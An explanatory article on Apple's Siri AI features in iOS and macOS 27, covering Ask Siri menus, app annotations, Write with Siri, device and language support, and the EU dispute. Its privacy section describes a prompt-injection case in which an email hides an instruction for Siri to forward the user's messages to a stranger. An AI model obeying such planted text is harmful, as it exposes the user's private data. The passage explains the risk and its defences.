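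Ask Siri works similarly for images on web pages. According to the technology site Gotechtor, iPhone users can touch and hold an image in Safari and ask about it without copying it or switching apps. iGeeksBlog's *macOS 27 Golden Gate is here* describes the Mac equivalent, in which the user right-clicks an unfamiliar image and asks what it is. Safari provides the menu in both cases, so the website's owner presumably doesn't have to do anything.

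The Mac version saves a step by letting the user type the question in the menu. According to MacStories' *macOS 27 Golden Gate*, the Ask Siri field is at the top of the menu, and users can select several files in Finder, the Mac's file browser, and ask about them all together.

That could be handy for adding up receipts, but only if Siri reads every file correctly. In a hands-on account that techyes (2026) reposted, apparently from The Verge, a tester asked for average scores from Cinebench, a processor speed test. One request worked, but the same wording later produced a single average of the single-core and multi-core scores, which is useless because they measure different things. Siri also had trouble with the rankings shown next to the user's results, and after a correction it still counted one score twice. One tester's reposted account is weak evidence of how often Siri makes such mistakes,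 but it's a good reason to check the arithmetic.

Apple also tested another way to use Siri with selected text on the Mac. MacRumors' *Apple's Secret Siri Interface Buried in macOS 27 Beta* (2026) reports that in July a Reddit user found a hidden icon in a test version of macOS 27. The icon floated at the top left of the selection and expanded into a small panel when the pointer passed over it. The panel combined editing tools, such as Rewrite and Proofread, with actions that depended on the context. Apple's *Turn on and activate Siri on Mac* lists the Control-click menu as a way to reach Siri but not the icon, so the experiment probably hasn't reached the public.

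### How the item gets into a menu

Menus display Ask Siri automatically, without developers adding it, "when there's content relevant for Siri", according to Apple's video *Modernize your UIKit app* (2026). UIKit is the older of Apple's two main toolkits for building iPhone apps. The video doesn't explain how the system determines what is relevant, but it recommends that developers give Siri better information by connecting parts of the screen to app entities.

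An app entity is a structured description of one piece of an app's content. In a photo app, each photo or album can be an entity. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* explains that the description covers what the thing is, how to identify it and which of its properties matter. For a photo, the properties might include a title, a date and a place. Developers don't have to reorganise their data, because an entity only describes content the app already has.

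A view annotation is the code that links an entity to a visible part of the screen, such as one thumbnail in a grid of photos. Without it, the system can draw the thumbnail but can't look up which photo it represents. In SwiftUI, Apple's newer toolkit, developers add the annotation with a modifier called `appEntityIdentifier`:

```swift
ForEach(photos) { photo in
    Thumbnail(photo: photo)
        .appEntityIdentifier(
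            EntityIdentifier(for: PhotoEntity.self, identifier: photo.id)
        )
        .contextMenu { Button("Share") { share(photo) } }
}
```

The first two lines create a thumbnail for every photo. One modifier attaches the photo's identifier to its thumbnail, and the last adds a context menu with a Share button. The menu code doesn't refer to Siri. The identifier has to be persistent, meaning it always refers to the same photo, so the system can get that photo's details from the app.

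According to Apple, developers can do the same in UIKit and in AppKit, the Mac toolkit. A second video, *Explore advanced App Intents features for Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Apple, 2026), covers some more complex screens. For a long list, developers can annotate the list as a whole, and the system fetches identifiers only when it needs them. This also lets Siri find items that the user selected and then scrolled out of sight, whereas an annotation on a single row disappears with the row. If one item fills the screen, like the song in a music player, developers instead attach the entity to a description of the user's current activity.

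### Dragging without a drag

An identifier shows which photo the user means, but Siri may also need the photo itself. It can get this through code that many apps already have for drag and drop. When someone drags a photo into an email, the photo app's drag handlers supply a copy. Ask Siri uses the same handlers:

1. The user touches and holds a photo and chooses Ask Siri.
2. The system starts a drag session in the photo app, although nobody is dragging anything.
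3. The drag handlers supply the photo, as they would for an email.
4. Siri uses the photo to answer the question.

This means an app that already supports dragging may not need new code to share its content with Siri. However, it can cause odd behaviour in apps that change their appearance when a drag starts. For example, a photo app might shrink its grid and show a row of albums where the user can drop the photo. If the user has only asked Siri a question, the albums would appear for no obvious reason, and might stay there because no drop follows.

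Apple therefore warns developers that a drag session can begin without a gesture. The `sessionWillBegin` method runs as the session starts, so Apple tells developers to put code that starts animations or opens windows requiring a response in `sessionDidMove` instead. A session that only loads content for Siri involves no movement, so the albums should stay hidden until somebody drags a photo.

Apple describes the system calling the handlers when someone invokes Apple Intelligence from a context menu, and the problem as being with what the app then displays. The warning does not appear to mean that Siri can take content from an app at any time.

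### What Siri can tell from the screen alone

Siri can read text and analyse images in whatever app is open, so onscreen awareness doesn't depend entirely on annotations. MacRumors' examples include translating a menu, explaining a chart and using something recognisable in a photo to work out where it was taken.

Without annotations, though, Siri can use only "what's in the pixels", as Apple puts it. In Apple's example, a music app displays an album and its tracks. Siri can read the track names but can't play the tracks, and it may be unable to answer a question about the artist if the name isn't visible. Once the developer annotates the screen, Siri can identify each track, answer more detailed questions and act on requests like "Play the third one".

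Two testers' experiences with Gmail fit this distinction. Jain got Siri to pick out the emails from an employer in a Gmail inbox that was already open on the screen. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, written in July, describes a request that required a search, and Siri could find the messages about deliveries only when the reviewer used Apple's Mail app instead of Gmail. Apple says Siri can draw on personal content in other companies' apps only when their developers connect that content to Spotlight, and Google may not have done this for Gmail by July.

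Web pages can pose a similar problem, because most of a long article is off the screen at any moment. The second beta of iOS 27.3 gave Siri access to whole web pages, which suggests that it often had access to only part of a page before then.

Annotations have to be quick as well as accurate. If an app takes too long to describe the items on the screen, Siri may ask the user to clarify or play the wrong song, and Apple warns that people can then give up. Apple's solution is to let the system request only the text that describes each item, without loading everything else from the app's database.

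### The grid that had no Ask Siri

In *How to get Ask Siri context menu button*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the developer Jordan reports that iOS 27 added Ask Siri to the context menus of grid items in Jordan's UIKit apps without any new code. Ask Siri didn't appear in the context menus of grid items in a SwiftUI app.

An Apple engineer replied by quoting the rule about relevant content and recommending `appEntityIdentifier` for each item, as in the code above. Jordan can try this, but it doesn't explain why the UIKit apps already had the item.

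Another developer suggested that either a draggable item or an attached entity "gives the system something to grab on to". That would fit if Jordan's UIKit grids supported dragging and the SwiftUI grid didn't, since Siri can load content through drag handlers. But neither Jordan nor the Apple engineer mentions dragging, so this is only a plausible guess. A developer could test it by making the SwiftUI items draggable, leaving out the annotations and checking whether Ask Siri appears.

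Suppose Jordan's SwiftUI app is the photo app from the earlier example, and a user wants to know about one picture from a wedding. If the app has no annotations, touching and holding the picture opens a menu with Share but no Ask Siri. The user can still swipe down and ask about the screen, or take a screenshot and ask about that. Either way, Siri receives a page of small thumbnails, so the user has to describe the right one. It may be easier to open the picture first so that it fills the screen. A neater workaround on a Mac is to press Command-Shift-6 and select just part of the screen.

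With annotations, Ask Siri should appear in the menu, and the user no longer has to describe the picture. What Siri can do next depends on how much the developer has provided. Apple's explanations imply roughly these results:

| Request | Without annotations | With annotations |
|---|---|---|
| "What building is this?" | Possible if the building is recognisable | Also possible, and Siri knows which photo the user means |
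| "When did I take this?" | Only if the date is visible | Yes, if the entity includes the date |
| "Add this to my Wedding album" | No | Only if the app also offers this action to Siri |

The last request needs more than an annotation because an entity describes a thing but not the actions people can take on it. Developers have to describe each action separately, using templates that Apple calls app schemas so that Siri can carry it out. Apple groups the schemas into categories such as mail, photos and messages.

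To send the picture to a friend through a different app, the photo app needs additional code that exports the picture in a form other apps can use. Apple's examples include "Text my wife this conversation", where Siri has to identify the conversation on the screen and then pass it to the app that sends the text.

### When Siri asks before acting

A conversation in Ask Siri usually begins with a question but can lead to an action, such as moving an appointment. Large language models can misinterpret a request and do something the user didn't want. Apple calls such unintended side effects "a known risk" and has Siri ask for confirmation before some actions that would noticeably affect the user's data or the outside world. In a sample calendar app, Siri can ask before it cancels next week's expedition.

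Whether Siri asks for confirmation can also depend on whether other people can see the item. Siri may change a personal appointment without asking, but check with the user before changing "Crew Lunch", an event with several attendees. Unless the developer marks an item as shared or public, Siri treats it as private and may skip the confirmation. Developers mark items using the `OwnershipProvidingEntity` protocol. In Apple's sample code, an event counts as shared if it has any attendees.

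The protection therefore depends partly on how careful each developer is. If the maker of a photo app forgot to mark shared albums, Siri might change one without asking, and everyone else who shares the album would see the change. Even when the marking is correct, Apple says only that Siri "may" ask for confirmation.

Messaging apps must pass an extra check in Xcode, Apple's software for building apps. An app that uses Apple's template for sending messages through Siri won't build unless it also has the template for drafting them. Apple says a draft is especially important when Siri needs the user's confirmation.

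### Privacy and security

A confirmation can also protect against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI model in content such as an email, document or web image. People will often use Ask Siri on content that somebody else made. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward other messages to a stranger. If Siri tried to follow the instruction, a user who read the confirmation could still refuse. A confirmation wouldn't prevent an attacker from making the summary misleading, because Siri doesn't ask for one before answering a question.

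Apple doesn't specifically discuss prompt injection when it explains confirmations. It refers developers to another session, *Secure your app*, for more ways to reduce the risks of letting AI act inside their apps.

Ask Siri has a privacy advantage over a general question about the screen because the user chooses what to ask about. But annotations can give Siri information that the user can't see. A photo's entity may include where it was taken, even if the app displays only the picture, and an annotated list can include selected items that are no longer in view. The user has no obvious way to check which details an app provides.

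Apple mainly addresses concerns about where such content goes with Private Cloud Compute, which it designed not to store requests. Users can also stop Siri from looking in particular apps for results, but Engadget describes this setting as part of search, so it may not remove Ask Siri from those apps' menus.

### Support in other companies' apps

It's hard to count the apps that have Ask Siri, because the item can appear in one menu of an app and be missing from another. Some developers, like Jordan, got it without doing anything. An app can show the item but give Siri very little information or no actions, so even a complete count wouldn't show how useful Ask Siri is.

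Tests over the summer suggest that support outside Apple's apps began slowly. *Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps* (Chawake, 2026) reported in July that the third beta of iOS 27 could take data from "select" third-party apps. MacPaw, a Mac software company, tried the macOS beta and found that Siri could send a message in Apple's Messages and set reminders every time, but couldn't send a message in WhatsApp or create a note in Bear. The tester behind the Cinebench example also found Siri much more capable with Apple's apps than with others.

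Only the Cinebench test used the Ask Siri menu item, and all of the tests took place before many developers had updated their apps. They are still relevant because a request that starts in a menu relies on the same entities and actions as one that starts with a spoken phrase. Developers had a good reason to begin with annotations, which take only a few lines once an app has entities and improve both kinds of request.

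Going beyond that will be harder for some apps. In the forum thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, a developer whose app controls loudspeakers couldn't find a suitable category among Apple's schemas. The developer wanted people to be able to say "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4" and called the lack of a matching category "a serious limitation". An earlier reply in the thread recommends a different way to connect such apps to Siri, but the developer still couldn't see how to make it work for settings that change constantly. Annotating the speaker on the screen might let Siri identify it, but wouldn't by itself let Siri change the bass.

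## Write with Siri on the keyboard

Write with Siri is a button above the on-screen keyboard that helps with text the user is still writing, whereas Ask Siri starts from content that already exists. Users can tap the button and describe an email for Siri to draft, or a change to one they have already typed. For people who use Siri AI, it replaces Writing Tools, the panel that came to the iPhone with iOS 18.1.

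### How Writing Tools worked

When the feature was new, Apple explained that users opened the panel from the menu for selected text and picked an option such as Professional or Friendly. Proofread corrected spelling and grammar, and Rewrite produced a new version of the text. Other buttons turned the text into a summary, a list or a table.

According to Apple's instructions for the iPad, a glowing line marks everything Proofread has changed. Users can go through the changes one by one, read an explanation of each and restore their own wording where they disagree. They can also switch between the old and new versions of the whole text before they tap Done.

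Besides preset buttons, the panel had a "Describe your change" field, where users could type a request such as "Make this more enthusiastic". Writing from scratch was more awkward because users had to turn on the ChatGPT extension, swipe up in the panel, tap Compose and describe the text they wanted.

All of this was easy to miss. Users had to select text first and then go through a menu, according to iThinkDifferent's *iOS 27 Beta 2 Puts Write with Siri Right on Your Keyboard*. An empty email has nothing to select, so people who needed help getting started were probably the least likely to find the panel. The iPad also had a shortcut icon in the corner of the keyboard, but it only helped users who knew what it meant.

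In May, a MacRumors reader complained that Apple's AI features were too hidden and guessed that 80% of people didn't know they existed. Another reader replied, "I know it exists. I simply refuse to use it." That reply suggests a more visible button won't persuade everyone to use them.

### What Bloomberg expected

According to a summary on longform.social, the keyboard option in Bloomberg's March report was meant to make Writing Tools "more visible". Thurrott's *Apple to Unveil the New Siri at WWDC 2026 in June* describes a feature at the top of the keyboard that would open the Writing Tools menu. If that is right, Apple was only adding a quicker way to open the existing menu.

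The plan looked bigger by 18 May, when Gurman (2026), in *Apple Readies AI Writing Help, App Shortcuts and Wallpapers for iOS 27*, described a new grammar checker and expanded writing tools integrated with Siri. Apple wanted to catch up with Google and Samsung, which already had advanced AI features on their phones. Besides the keyboard option, there would be a "Help Me Write" button that, according to Apple World Today (2026), appears when someone calls Siri while typing.

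MacRumors' *Apple Expanding AI Writing Tools With Grammar Checker in iOS 27* compares the grammar checker to the writing assistant Grammarly. A translucent menu would slide up from the bottom of the screen and show suggested revisions next to the original text. Users could accept or reject each revision, or approve or ignore them all. They could also pause checking and jump between flagged passages.

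The most popular comment under that article, with 20 votes, came from a reader who would "settle for them just fixing the iOS keyboard".

### One email from start to finish

Write with Siri first appeared in the second beta of iOS 27, on 22 June. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* has the most detailed description of that version.

Suppose a tenant has written a long, chatty email to their landlord about a boiler that broke on Tuesday. Before sending it, the tenant wants to make it shorter and more formal. In the June beta, this would have gone as follows:

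1. The tenant taps a small Siri button next to the three predicted words above the keyboard. If the email were still empty, a much more prominent "Write with Siri" prompt would appear there instead.
2. A text field expands from the Dynamic Island. The tenant types "Make this shorter and more formal, but keep the dates".
3. Siri changes the email where it is, so the tenant doesn't have to copy anything.
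4. A panel opens at the bottom of the screen, where the tenant can compare the email before and after the change or undo it.
5. The tenant notices that the new version doesn't ask for an answer, taps "Edit with Siri" in the same panel and types "Ask for a reply by Friday".

The comparison in the fourth step is easy to skip but worth doing. If Siri had cut the sentence about a plumber's visit on Thursday, the shorter email would still read well, and the tenant might not notice the omission without seeing the original.

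The panel also resembles a menu Bloomberg described in May, which showed revisions beside the original at the bottom of the screen. Bloomberg's sources may have seen an early version of this panel, although Bloomberg connected the menu with grammar checking.

*Write Emails Using Siri AI* (Intriago, 2026), dated 24 August, is the closest walk-through to the September release and uses a late beta on an iPhone 15 Pro. The first steps were unchanged. Intriago opened a new email, tapped Write with Siri and described the content and tone. To send a typed description, users tap a search icon on the keyboard, presumably because they also use the same field for searching. If they dictate the description, Siri starts writing when they stop speaking. This is convenient, but Siri might start too early if they pause to think.

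Intriago made changes slightly differently, by selecting the text, tapping Rewrite and then tapping Edit with Siri. Intriago doesn't say whether Rewrite changes the text immediately or only leads to the next button, and doesn't mention the before-and-after comparison, though a short tip could easily leave that out.

According to Apple's user guide, Siri AI in the released version can write a draft, summarise information, proofread an email and give feedback on the user's writing. The large prompt and the description field were in both the June and August versions, so they very likely shipped. It is less certain that the small button and the comparison panel did, because the evidence for them comes mainly from the June beta.

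### Describing a change instead of picking one

The tenant wanted a shorter, more formal email that kept the original dates. A written request can include all three requirements. With the old buttons, they could have chosen Concise or Professional, but neither let them specify that the dates must stay the same.

"Describe your change" already allowed requests like this. The bigger difference is that Siri can use information from elsewhere on the phone, while Writing Tools worked with the text in front of the user. For example, the tenant could ask Siri to add the date of their first complaint, and Siri could look for that date in their earlier messages. Siri can also write a first draft without the ChatGPT extension.

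Tapping a preset button such as Concise was quicker than typing a request for fewer words, especially for someone who finds typing hard. The buttons also showed people what they could ask for. With an empty field, users have to think of requests themselves, and "make this better" tells Siri little about what to change.

People who repeat the same task many times a day lose the most from the change. In the developer forum thread *New Apple Intelligence*, a user who works in several languages, most of them not their own, called Writing Tools "revolutionary". Their shortcut proofread a text and replaced all of it in one step. After the change, they were pasting the text into Siri, copying the answer and pasting it back.

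They may not need to do that, because Write with Siri works directly in most apps that use Apple's standard text components, according to 9to5Mac. This user may write in an app where it doesn't work, or the button may never have appeared. Even when everything works, describing the task to Siri takes longer than using a shortcut already set up for it.

Apple also warns on its product page that "usage limits may apply" to the new feature, but doesn't give a number. It gives the same warning for Apple Intelligence as a whole in macOS 27, so going back to Writing Tools may not avoid the limits.

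### Buttons that came back in testing

Apple seems to have seen the value of presets. The hidden panel in the July beta of macOS 27 had buttons for Rewrite, Proofread, "How does this sound?" and Edit with Siri, and it could summarise the selected text or list its key points. According to MacRumors, the panel was clearly unfinished and some of its buttons did nothing. One reader who had wondered why Writing Tools had disappeared from the menu guessed that this panel was the reason.

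A few days later, a forum member found a redesigned toolbar in the Mac's Mail app. MacRumors' *macOS 27 Beta Reworks Mail's Compose Window Around Siri AI* (2026) reports that Write with Siri took the most prominent position and the usual formatting controls moved to the right. Those controls disappeared once the user started typing a request. If the user chose a suggested reply, the toolbar offered Edit with Siri, Proofread, Rewrite and "How does this sound?".

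The toolbar was also off by default, and in the fourth beta it appeared only when the user replied to a message. Readers disliked it. One wrote, "Please do not copy the CoPilot litter all over Windows," referring to Microsoft's assistant, in a comment that received 32 votes. Another thought the existing menu options were enough.

As with the panel, there is no sign that the toolbar reached the public. Still, Intriago's iPhone had a Rewrite button in August, two months after 9to5Mac reported that the old panel was gone, so at least one general-purpose button was available just before the release. Intriago doesn't mention Friendly, Professional or Concise. A mix of the two approaches makes sense because common tasks get a button and people can type a description when the buttons don't fit.

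### Matching the recipient

In Mail and Messages, Siri can imitate how the user normally writes to a particular person, including tone and punctuation. In Apple's example, a user who usually sends their manager short bullet points gets a draft in the same format. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* says that Smart Reply, which suggests quick answers to incoming messages, also draws on the user's style.

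BGR's *5 Siri AI Features That Will Change How You Use Your iPhone* finds this more impressive than plain drafting. Generic AI text sounds wrong in a message to an old friend, and rewriting it by hand can take as long as writing the message yourself.

The feature should work best for people the user writes to often, since it has few or no earlier messages to draw from when they email a stranger. It can also copy a style the user no longer wants. For example, our tenant may have always sent the landlord cheerful messages with three exclamation marks but now want to sound serious. An explicit request for a formal email should presumably override old habits, but Apple doesn't explain how Siri handles the conflict.

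Neither Apple nor the reviewers give any measure of how close the imitation is. Recipients can judge that better than the person who asked for the draft.

### Proofreading without asking

In iOS 27, spelling and grammar suggestions appear while the user types, including in most third-party apps. Previously, the user had to tap the Proofread button to check their writing.

Bloomberg correctly predicted this grammar checker, but it's less clear whether the reported controls were included. Apple's brief descriptions don't mention a way to accept all suggestions at once, pause the checking or jump between flagged passages. They also don't mention explanations for each correction, which Writing Tools offered and which are useful for anyone trying to improve their writing in a second language.

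Apple is inconsistent about whether automatic proofreading is part of Siri. In its June announcement, Apple wrote that Siri "now automatically proofreads" as people type. On its product page, Apple lists "Proofread as you type" separately from Write with Siri and attributes it to Apple Intelligence. The product page suggests that people may get automatic proofreading without Siri AI, but Apple doesn't say so explicitly.

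Readers who disliked the other writing features viewed proofreading more favorably. In the comments on the MacRumors article about smarter Writing Tools, one professional writer threatened to leave Apple if they couldn't turn the AI off, while another reader called proofreading "invaluable".

### The same request by voice

The tenant could say, "Siri, make this shorter and more formal," instead of using the keyboard. According to 9to5Mac, Siri uses onscreen awareness to work out that the request is about the text in the current app.

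According to Intriago, people can ask Siri to draft a new email from the Home Screen or any app, and then ask it to send the email when they are happy with it.

This probably accounts for "Help Me Write". No button with that name appears in descriptions of the betas or the released software, but someone who activates Siri while writing can still ask for help with the text.

People can also use voice when the keyboard button is missing. This is less practical in an open-plan office, where they might not want to be overheard.

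### Why Writing Tools disappears

In the forum thread *Experience with Siri AI*, a tester reported that Writing Tools had disappeared from their Mac after they turned on Siri AI in the first beta, and asked whether this was a known problem. Another user suggested that the removal was deliberate, noting that Writing Tools didn't appear in Apple's June keynote and that Siri did the same jobs in the demonstrations.

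They were right, but Apple hadn't made it obvious. In June it promised "integrated Writing Tools that are more powerful than ever", which sounds like an improvement to the panel rather than its removal. The keyboard button arrived on the iPhone only with the second beta, so for the first two weeks testers with Siri AI seem to have had no button for either the old tools or the new ones.

The replacement also affects apps that have a Writing Tools button of their own, for example in a toolbar. Developers decide whether to show the button by checking a property called `isWritingToolsAvailable`, which returns YES or NO. It belongs to `UIWritingToolsCoordinator`, the part of UIKit that connects Writing Tools to text views an app builds for itself. In Swift, Apple's programming language, the check takes one line:

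```swift
writingToolsButton.isHidden = !UIWritingToolsCoordinator.isWritingToolsAvailable
```

Apple's earlier documentation warned that Writing Tools might be unavailable because of the device or because the system wasn't ready. The iOS 27 version mentions only the device. When a developer asked whether the behaviour had changed, in the thread *UIWritingToolsCoordinator isWritingToolsAvailable Functionality on iOS 27*, an Apple engineer replied that the new wording was simply more accurate. The `isWritingToolsAvailable` property returns YES even if the user hasn't turned on Apple Intelligence or the phone is still downloading the necessary files.

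According to the engineer, it returns NO in only two cases: the hardware can't run Writing Tools, or the user has enabled Siri AI. Apps should therefore behave like this:

| The user's device | Value | The app's own button |
|---|---|---|
| Can't run Writing Tools | NO | Hidden |
| Can run them, but they are off or still downloading | YES | Shown, and opens Settings |
| Has Writing Tools ready, without Siri AI | YES | Shown, and opens Writing Tools |
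| Has Siri AI on | NO | Hidden |

The engineer explains the last row by saying that Siri AI "offers broader functionality". That's true, but broader functionality isn't necessarily faster for the forum user who lost their proofreading shortcut.

The rule can also lead developers to make mistakes. The oldest iPhone models and new ones with Siri AI both return NO, so an app that responds with "Your phone doesn't support Writing Tools" would be wrong about the new ones. An app that checks only when it opens could keep showing a Writing Tools button after the user switches to Siri AI.

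### What people without Siri AI see

Writing Tools still exists in iOS 27. Apple directs anyone who isn't using Siri AI to the instructions for the old feature in its user guide. 9to5Mac was describing phones with Siri AI turned on when it reported that Apple had removed the panel, as was iThinkDifferent when it reported that the new button replaced the old one "entirely".

The Mac works the same way. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve and summarise content on Mac* covers macOS 27 and still lists Friendly, Professional and Concise, along with Proofread, Summarise and a field for describing a change. Composing a text from scratch in the panel still requires ChatGPT. Apple sends Siri AI users to a separate page about Write with Siri.

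Returning to Siri Classic should therefore bring back the buttons, just as it restores the old swipe for notifications. But it would also mean giving up the rest of Siri AI, which is a lot to lose for three tone buttons. Phones that can't run Apple Intelligence have neither version.

### A button that comes and goes

In another forum thread, *Writing tools*, a user complained that the new arrangement was unstable, with the option appearing sometimes on the keyboard, sometimes in the right-click menu and sometimes not at all. They asked Apple to restore the separate menu item, which they thought had worked very well.

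Some of this may be intentional. A small button replaces the large prompt as soon as the user types, and a physical keyboard has no row of suggestions to hold either one. An app with unusual text fields may not support Write with Siri, and may also hide its own Writing Tools button, as Apple advises. Someone who uses several apps could easily see different arrangements without any of them being a fault.

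But that doesn't explain the whole complaint, since the user also found proofreading unreliable. Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations team asked for a detailed bug report. Chen also replied to the multilingual user, but only pointed them to an existing thread on the same subject.

Chen didn't offer a fix in either thread, and Pandey and Levytam listed none in their November highlights of the first two iOS 27.3 betas. Apple may have corrected individual faults without announcing it, but the separate Writing Tools menu hasn't returned for people who use Siri AI.

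## Who gets the new controls, and how to turn them off

The three new controls in iOS 27 are part of Siri AI, so they are available only if the iPhone supports Siri AI and is set to one of its languages, the owner is in a place where Apple offers it, and the owner has turned it on. For example, someone with an iPhone 17 in Belfast can choose Ask Siri from a photo's menu, but someone in Dublin with the same phone and software can't.

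### Which devices can run it

Apple's user guide lists 33 iPhones that can run iOS 27, from the iPhone 11 to the iPhone 18 Pro Max. Nineteen of them, including the basic iPhone 15 and the 15 Plus, can't run Siri AI, which needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any model from the iPhone 16 range onwards.

Siri AI also runs on Macs and iPads with an M1 chip or later, on the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, and on the Vision Pro. Apple says recent Apple Watches can use it, but only with a compatible iPhone nearby.

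### Languages

At launch, Siri AI worked only in English. During the beta, MacRumors listed eight national varieties, including Indian, South African and Irish English. In Ireland, the Irish variety works on Macs but is of little use on iPhones.

French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish followed on 26 October with iOS 27.2. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a statement in which Apple promised traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. mobiFlip's *Deutsch ist nicht dabei* (2026) expects these four in iOS 27.3. Its second beta came out on 16 November, so Siri AI most likely still had six languages at the start of December.

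Nicolas (2026) points out in *Siri AI* that German is missing from both groups. Other Apple Intelligence features already work in German, so a German speaker in Zurich can use those but has to switch the phone to another language to use Siri AI.

Danish, Dutch, Italian, Swedish and simplified Chinese are in the same position. All of these except Chinese are spoken mostly in the European Union, where iPhones can't have Siri AI. That may be why Apple has left them until later, but this is a guess.

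### Why European iPhones don't have it

Apple introduced Siri AI on 8 June and announced the same day that iPhones and iPads in the EU wouldn't get it with the autumn updates. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms, called gatekeepers, to give competitors access on equal terms.

The DMA applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. For Apple, these are the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS. According to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026), Europeans can use Siri AI on the Mac and Vision Pro because those devices' operating systems aren't on the list.

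Apple promised Siri AI to Apple Watch users in the EU in its main announcement, but ruled this out in a separate statement about Europe the same day, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. The October statement confirms that these users can't use it.

In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argues that offering Siri AI in the EU would immediately require it to let any other assistant read users' private data and control their apps. An attacker could then hijack a poorly protected assistant to steal passwords or alter files. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

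The Commission answered the next day. "The decision not to roll out Siri AI in the EU is Apple's," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to Chan (2026) in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. Regnier said Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, and that the Commission could not grant one, just as a police officer could not exempt a driver from the speed limit. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that Apple must give other companies features equivalent to Siri's, "subject to user consent".

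The exemption and the gradual introduction could well be the same plan. Apple's proposal would have given Siri AI full access to the phone from the first day, while competitors might have had to wait up to 18 months for theirs. Apple saw the delay as time to make access safe, but the Commission thought it would give Siri AI a head start.

The Commission is right that the DMA doesn't ban new products and that Apple chose to hold Siri AI back. But the law does set a condition for launching it, and Apple would have risked a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover if it had released Siri AI on European iPhones and dealt with competitors later.

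The two sides also seem to disagree about how much consent protects users. In comments dated 13 May on a similar case about Google's Android, Apple (2026) argued that people can't keep track of lasting permissions for several assistants at once, so the operating system has to check what each assistant does. The concern is reasonable, since hidden instructions in an email could mislead any assistant, but it doesn't show that competitors need to wait 18 months.

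### Buttons, wake phrases and gestures

Neither Apple's June statement nor the Commission's answer addresses whether other assistants should be able to use the side button, a spoken phrase or a swipe. Apple focuses on private data and control of apps. The Commission's demand for "equivalent features" is broad enough to include ways of starting an assistant.

The Android case, in which the Commission set out what the same article of the DMA requires of Google, gives a better idea of what that could mean. The Commission's April draft would have let competing assistants listen for their own wake phrases on Android phones. Apple objected that the phones might record people by accident and that constant listening would affect performance.

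In the same comments, however, Apple suggested an alternative in which a "trusted OS agent" would carry out requests on behalf of other assistants, which could then have "equivalent invocation methods" to the phone maker's own. Trusted System Agent sounds like the iPhone version of this idea. If it is, Apple was probably willing to share ways of starting an assistant, provided that its own software controlled what the assistant did next. Invocation is therefore likely to be part of the dispute, but access to data and apps looks harder to settle.

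The European Commission adopted its final Android decision on 16 July. The decision covers 11 features, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* reports that Google must comply by 2027. It doesn't bind Apple, which had already warned that applying the draft measures to iOS would be "fundamentally incompatible" with the way it designs products.

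### Where the dispute stands

The tone has improved since June, when Apple accused the regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively". On 30 June, Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, held a video call, reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has promised to continue the discussions, and by 26 October Apple was "working constructively with the EU".

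None of this has led to a European launch date. Apple's news page for Apple Intelligence lists several announcements up to 13 November, but no European launch. In June, a MacRumors reader said the wait for Europeans would depend on "who will blink first apple or the EU". Neither seemed to have given way by early December.

For now, users in the EU can still Control-click a photo on a Mac and ask Siri about it. Changing the iPhone's settings doesn't get around the EU restriction, according to Engadget. In its June statement, Apple referred to "users in the EU" but didn't explain whether that includes visitors from outside the EU.

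### China

Apple has withheld Siri AI and the other new Apple Intelligence features from all its devices in China, including the Mac. The only explanation it gave in June was that it was working through "regulatory requirements". 9to5Mac's September report on Apple's language plans still describes Apple Intelligence as unavailable there.

Apple has promised support for traditional Chinese this year. This will mainly help people in places such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, because mainland China uses simplified characters.

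### Turning Siri AI on

Siri AI is optional even on a phone that meets every condition. During testing, a prompt let people accept or decline it after they installed iOS 27. Anyone who declined can open Settings, tap Siri, then Turn On Siri, and choose "Try Siri AI (Beta)".

In the test versions, some people then had to join a waitlist. Engadget reported waits of a few minutes to a few days, and one MacRumors reader said they had been waiting since Saturday morning.

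Apple's current instructions for turning on Siri don't mention a waitlist. The waitlist may have ended with the public release, but the instructions are too brief to confirm that. The beta label remains, so users can still expect unfinished features and mistakes.

The usage limits exist because some features rely on powerful models on Apple's servers. Most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, include a higher limit, so two people with identical phones could have the same buttons but different limits.

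### Going back to Siri Classic, or turning Siri off

People who don't like Siri AI can return to the previous version or do without Siri altogether. Both start in the same place, and the order of Apple's instructions suggests that users have to turn Siri off before they can choose the older version:

1. Open Settings and tap Siri.
2. Tap Turn Off Siri at the bottom, then tap it again to confirm. Anyone who wants no Siri at all can stop here.
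3. Tap Turn On Siri.
4. Tap Use Siri Classic.

With Siri Classic, users can still hold the side button or say "Siri" or "Hey Siri", but they lose the new controls and get back the old notification swipe and Writing Tools. It isn't clear whether Siri Classic keeps the new pill-shaped animation or brings back the glow around the screen.

Turning Siri off also disables the button and the spoken phrases. The new controls can reach Siri AI only when it is on, so turning Siri off removes more than switching to Siri Classic does, with no added benefit.

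| User | Siri in the Dynamic Island | Ask Siri in menus | Write with Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI on, iPhone with a Dynamic Island | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Siri AI on, iPhone 16e or 17e | No island; swipe from the top unknown | Yes | Yes |
| On the waitlist | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Siri Classic on a compatible iPhone | No swipe; animation unknown | No | No |
| Siri turned off | No | No | No |
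| iPhone 11 to iPhone 15 Plus | No | No | No |
| Compatible iPhone set to German | No | No | No |
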